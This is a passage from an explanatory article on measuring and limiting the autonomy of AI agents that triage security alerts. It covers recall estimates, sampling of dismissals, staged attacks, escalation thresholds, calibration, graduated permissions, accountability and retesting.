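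Suppose the AI escalates 40 real attacks, the analysts escalate 45, and 36 appear on both lists. The AI caught 36 of the analysts' 45, or 80%. If the AI and the analysts miss attacks independently, the AI's 40 are also about 80% of all the attacks, so there were about 50. Together they found 49, which leaves about one that both missed. In practice, some attacks are hard for both to detect, so the number they both missed is probably higher.

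The drawbacks are that analysts still have to do all their usual work during the test and that a few weeks may bring very few real attacks. A SOC with two attacks in a month can learn a lot about the AI's false alarms but almost nothing about its recall.

### Rechecking a sample of dismissals

Once an AI is closing alerts, analysts can reinvestigate a random sample of the ones it dismissed. This can find attacks that nobody suspected, but it requires reviewing many alerts.

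If a share p of the dismissals are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no wrong dismissals is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence when the sample contains no wrong dismissals. For small error rates, this is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Dismissals reviewed without finding a miss | Highest plausible share that are wrong | Possible misses per 100,000 dismissals |
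|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Ruling out a miss rate of one per 10,000 dismissals takes about 30,000 reviews. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* that an analyst spends about an hour reviewing each detection. At that pace, the reviews would take one person about 15 years.

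An agent can have poor recall even when a large sample of its dismissals contains no missed attacks. In the earlier example with 100,000 alerts, the agent escalated 60 attack alerts and dismissed the other 40, along with 99,800 harmless ones. A random sample of 300 dismissals would have an 89% chance of including none of those 40. If a SOC reviewed 1,000 dismissals and found no attacks, it could rule out more than about 300 missed attack alerts. But with only 60 caught, recall could still be as low as 17%.

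The formula also holds only if reviewers recognize every miss they see. If they recognize only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. Reviewers may be especially likely to overlook misses if they know the AI dismissed every alert in the sample. The SOC can reduce this problem by mixing in escalated alerts and hiding the AI's verdicts. If reviewers find one miss, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, but investigating that miss may be more useful than the revised bound.

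A SOC can make better use of its reviewers by oversampling the dismissals that are most likely to be wrong or would do the most harm if wrong. These might include dismissals of alerts about important servers and dismissals made after a search returned no results. The SOC should still draw some alerts at random from all dismissals, because a targeted sample finds only the kinds of error that somebody expected. To estimate the overall error rate, it has to weight each group's error rate by that group's share of all dismissals.

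### Testing with known attacks

To measure recall directly, a SOC needs alerts that it knows came from attacks. It can replay alerts from past incidents or stage new attacks, then check whether the AI escalates the alerts.

Replaying past alerts costs little and tests the AI on the SOC's own systems and customs. Khanna and colleagues tested general-purpose models on 1,000 detections from Windows machines that human analysts had already labeled. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly labeled 97% of the harmless detections but only 47% of the malicious ones. The models had no tools for gathering more evidence, and newer ones may do better. But a SOC considering a similar setup would want to know whether its AI tends to miss malicious activity before letting it close any alerts.

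A replay can reveal the answer to the agent. The agent may find the old ticket in which an analyst confirmed the attack, or look up a domain that antivirus engines began flagging only after the incident. The SOC should limit the agent to information that existed when the alert fired. The SOC also can't replay attacks it never discovered, and its AI may miss those same attacks.

In a staged attack, testers imitate an intruder on the real network or a copy of it. Elastic Security Labs' *Evaluating LLMs for SOC automation* describes one such test. Researchers plant a realistic intrusion in a live deployment of the company's security software, give different models the same tasks, record each tool call and its inputs, and then judge the results blind.

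The rule of three also applies to staged attacks. If an AI escalates all 30 staged attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. It would have to escalate 300 out of 300 to lower that bound to 1%. But 30 staged attacks are far more informative about recall than 30 randomly sampled dismissals, which would almost certainly all be harmless.

These bounds cover only attacks like the ones the testers staged. Thirty attacks that use stolen passwords won't show how the AI handles a malicious software update. Testers should stage a range of attacks, including some that raise only one alert, and disguise their accounts and machines so the AI can't recognize a scheduled exercise. A staged attack that raises no alert reveals a gap in detection but doesn't test triage.

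Testers can also withhold evidence from the AI. In Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, an executive at the vendor Exaforce suggests asking how reliable an AI's answers are when a data source is missing, and whether it pauses or carries on. A SOC can test this by cutting off the agent's access to the mail log and replaying an attack that, apart from the alert, leaves traces only in that log. The agent should escalate the alert or report that it can't decide.

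### How likely an attack must be before escalation

No test will show that an AI never misses an attack, so a SOC has to decide how much risk justifies escalating an alert. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* uses a standard approach from decision theory and compares the harm of closing a real attack with the harm of escalating a harmless alert.

Let p be the probability that an alert comes from an attack, C_FN the cost of a missed attack, and C_FP the cost of a false alarm. Dismissing the alert has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. The two are equal when p reaches this threshold:

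**t\* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)**

When the probability of an attack is above the threshold, escalating the alert does less expected harm than closing it. If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, so the SOC should escalate an alert even if it is about 90% likely to be harmless. If a missed attack does 1,000 times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 0.001.

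The harm from each kind of error is hard to estimate. A false alarm takes some analyst time, but the harm from a missed attack depends on the machine and on whether another alert would soon expose the same intruder. A SOC might therefore set a much lower escalation threshold for its directory servers than for guest laptops. The formula also assumes that someone has time to investigate each escalation. If the queue is already full, an extra false alarm may delay the investigation of a real attack, so it does more harm than the lost minutes alone.

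The researchers tested the threshold in a simulation in January 2026, using a public dataset of network traffic and two classifiers. The first rule escalated alerts scored at 50% or more. The second required 70%, to represent analysts who act only when a displayed confidence score is high. The third used adjusted probabilities and the 9% threshold. They counted each missed attack as 10 and each false alarm as 1.

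| Classifier | Escalation rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | 9%, adjusted | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | 9%, adjusted | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

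The lower threshold missed far fewer attacks than the 50% rule but raised about 6,000 to 7,400 more false alarms. No analysts took part, and the 70% rule is an assumption about how they behave, so the simulation can't show that displaying a better confidence score improves human decisions. The researchers also changed the threshold and adjusted the probabilities at the same time, so it's unclear how much each contributed. An added safety rule to escalate uncertain alerts, those with probabilities between 45% and 55%, had no effect because the 9% threshold already escalated them.

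### Probabilities a SOC can use

The threshold works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 9% of the alerts scored at 9% turn out to be attacks. If an AI scores a group of alerts at 2% but 15% of them are attacks, a SOC with a 9% threshold will dismiss alerts it should escalate.

Calibration also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose half the alerts in a test are attacks, and an AI gives one alert a well-calibrated score of 50%. The evidence in that alert hasn't changed the odds of an attack. In a SOC where one alert in 10,000 is an attack, the same evidence would justify a probability of only 0.01%. Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful triage, because an AI that gave every alert in that SOC a score of 0.01% would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't distinguish attacks from harmless activity.

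A language model's confidence in its label can also be misleading when the model reasons before answering. Khanna and colleagues at the security company CrowdStrike trained a model to write out its reasoning about a detection and then label the detection malicious or benign. The written reasoning already contained the conclusion, so the model gave its label a probability near 100% whether the label was right or wrong.

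They therefore trained a second model to read the detection, the reasoning and the label, and estimate the probability that the label was correct. An untrained model scored all the detections so similarly that none reached the threshold for automatic closing. With the trained model, the system closed 65% of the harmless detections in the final test.

The SOC's analysts said they were comfortable with automatic closing if 98% of the closed detections were harmless. The researchers chose a cutoff that met this target on two weeks of data, but only 90.8% of the detections it closed in the following week's data were harmless. CrowdStrike's blog post *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* presents the final results under the 98% target and doesn't mention the drop.

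Where attacks are rare, an AI can meet a target for the share of correct closures and still close many of the attacks, so a SOC should also limit the share of attacks that the AI may close. Judging by the published error rates, about 60% of the detections in this test were malicious, and the system closed roughly 4% of those.

### Widening permission step by step

SOCs usually start by having an AI recommend verdicts for analysts to approve. The Exaforce executive describes teams that then let it act alone, within limits they set, on the types of alert it has handled well. According to Help Net Security's article on Gartner, both Gartner's guidance and current practice favor granting autonomy separately for each category of action, with human approval as the default.

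Elastic describes how its own security team divides the work:

- Fixed database queries look for known harmless explanations. If one matches, the software closes the alert without using AI.
- An AI agent examines the remaining alerts, along with information from more than 20 sources. The software closes those that the agent calls false positives with high confidence.
- Every other alert becomes a case. Specialized agents add facts without giving a verdict, and a final agent reviews the case. The software closes it if this agent is highly confident that it is a false positive, and otherwise leaves it for an analyst.

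Fixed queries are sensible for well-understood patterns because they give the same answer every time, and an attacker can't use persuasive wording to change the answer. But the queries need testing too. One closes an alert if someone recently made a low-risk login from the same internet address, which an intruder working through an employee's laptop could share. The software may run up to 16 such queries on an alert, and any match is enough to close it, so each added query is another way an attack could be dismissed by mistake.

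The agents' "high" confidence is also only a label the model writes. A SOC copying this design should check how often high-confidence dismissals are wrong before letting the agents close alerts. In Elastic's product, customers can turn on automatic closing.

Stellar Cyber's manual recommends starting with a few critical alerts, reviewing the verdicts for a week, and expanding once the results are satisfactory. Critical alerts are a sensible start while the AI only makes recommendations, because analysts will examine those alerts anyway. Low-stakes alerts are a safer start for automatic closing. A week is also a short trial, because even if analysts review 100 dismissals in that time and find no errors, as many as 3% of all dismissals could still be wrong.

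For most actions, reversibility is a useful guide to whether the AI should need a person's approval. An AI that isolates a hospital server may interrupt care before anyone can reverse it, so a person should normally approve that first. A dismissed alert is easy to reopen but rarely gets a second look, so the SOC should set triggers for reopening it, such as a new alert on the same account or a new warning about a domain in the closed alert. The SOC also has to keep the underlying logs long enough for a second investigation.

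Automatic triggers can miss cases that need reanalysis. Stellar Cyber's software reanalyzes a case when new alerts raise its severity score by at least 10 points. If the score is already near the top of the scale, it may not be able to rise that much, and someone has to start the reanalysis by hand.

A SOC can also set conditions the AI must meet before it closes an alert of a permitted type. AIDA, for example, requires positive evidence that the activity was harmless.

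### Who is accountable

An adviser at the security company Splunk writes in TechRadar's *Trust and judgement* that when an AI wrongly closes an alert, responsibility remains with the organization, and usually with its CISO. This is an opinion, not a legal analysis, but it reflects who has to explain a breach to the board and regulators.

Within the SOC, whoever makes a decision should be accountable for it. An analyst who approves a dismissal is accountable for it, although a manager who expects 300 approvals a shift shares the blame for careless ones. If the AI closes an alert that no analyst sees, the person who allowed it to close alerts of that type is accountable. The SOC should record who gave this permission, what tests supported it, and when it expires.

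The organization also needs the investigation record to reconstruct the AI's decision. Help Net Security's article on Gartner recommends that analysts be able to copy a query from the record and rerun it in the original system.

### When to test again

A good test result applies to a particular model, network and triage policy. If any of these changes, the result may no longer hold.

Chen, Long and Wang (2026) describe *REFINE*, a system built at Baidu in which an AI writes and repeatedly revises its own triage instructions. For each of four kinds of alert, the AI used 100 past alerts, and the researchers accepted only instructions that led the agent to escalate every real threat in those 100. They then tested the instructions on 150 later alerts of each kind.

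Recall stayed at 100% for three kinds of alert but fell to about 81% for alerts about suspicious programs, where the agent missed roughly 12 of 60 threats. The perfect scores are also uncertain. One of the later sets contained only five threats, so catching all five is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 45%.

On alerts about possible password theft, the agent still caught all 19 threats, but its accuracy fell from 91% to 54%. Almost 88% of the harmless alerts in the later set came from programs that hadn't appeared in the earlier one, including new security software. The agent correctly dismissed 87.5% of harmless alerts from familiar programs but only 47.4% of those from new ones. These errors wasted analysts' time, which is safer than missing an attack.

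A SOC's policy can change too, which changes the correct verdict on alerts that look the same. Chen and colleagues give the example of analysts who escalate alerts about a malicious address until the company's firewall blocks it, then dismiss the same alerts afterward. Their labels come from analysts' everyday decisions, so testing against them measures whether the AI follows the SOC's current practice, not whether that practice catches every attack.

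REFINE's design includes rechecking a sample of the alerts the agent has closed. A single missed threat or a significant drop in accuracy triggers a new round of revisions. If no version catches every threat in the latest past alerts, the alerts go back to people. A SOC with an ordinary triage agent could adopt a similar policy, although it may take a long time to find the first miss because only a sample is rechecked.

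SOCs should also keep a fixed set of past incidents and staged attacks to rerun whenever a vendor changes the model or its instructions, which means the vendor must announce such changes. Buyers' guides are starting to cover the problem. SC Media's *Guide helps organizations evaluate AI in security operations centers* (2026) describes one, written with help from the vendor Prophet Security, that recommends testing how an AI adapts to a changing environment.

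Keeping an AI accurate takes continuing work. In Prophet Security's survey, 72% of AI users had tried to build their own tools, and 46% of those projects never reached production or were later abandoned or replaced. Help Net Security's article on Gartner attributes the failures to maintenance, including the difficulty of keeping accuracy stable after the original engineers moved on.

### The case for wide or narrow autonomy

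The best argument for letting AI close many alerts is that often nobody would investigate them otherwise. Teams leave alerts unopened, and up to 40% of organizations in Prophet Security's survey had also turned off detection rules because they couldn't handle the volume. An attack that only one of those rules would have detected now raises no alert. If AI triage lets a SOC turn the rules back on, the SOC could catch more attacks even if the AI's recall is mediocre.

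Attackers' speed is another reason. Elastic says that AI-assisted attacks have shortened the time from first access to data theft from days to hours. If an alert waits until morning, analysts may see it too late to prevent the theft. But this is mainly a reason to investigate and escalate quickly. Closing harmless alerts quickly helps only indirectly, by letting analysts reach the serious ones sooner.

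The case for limiting which alerts an AI may close is that wrong dismissals usually go unnoticed, and finding one by random sampling may take thousands of reviews. An AI can also repeat the same mistake on every shift, while a second analyst might notice what the first one missed. An attacker who finds a pattern the AI always dismisses can keep using it. Stellar Cyber keeps human review despite its 99.7% agreement rate, and its marketing manager told Help Net Security that a single missed call "could compound into a disastrous incident".

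Much of the disagreement depends on what would happen to an alert without the AI. If nobody would have opened it, an AI can hardly make things worse by examining it, and every real attack it escalates is a gain. If an experienced analyst would have investigated it properly, the AI has to match that analyst's recall before the SOC can let it close the alert without adding risk. A SOC can therefore give an AI wide freedom in its neglected backlog while keeping people in charge of the alerts they already handle well. It should still keep the backlog alerts that the AI dismisses available for later searches and sampling, so that closing a ticket doesn't make an unexamined risk look resolved.
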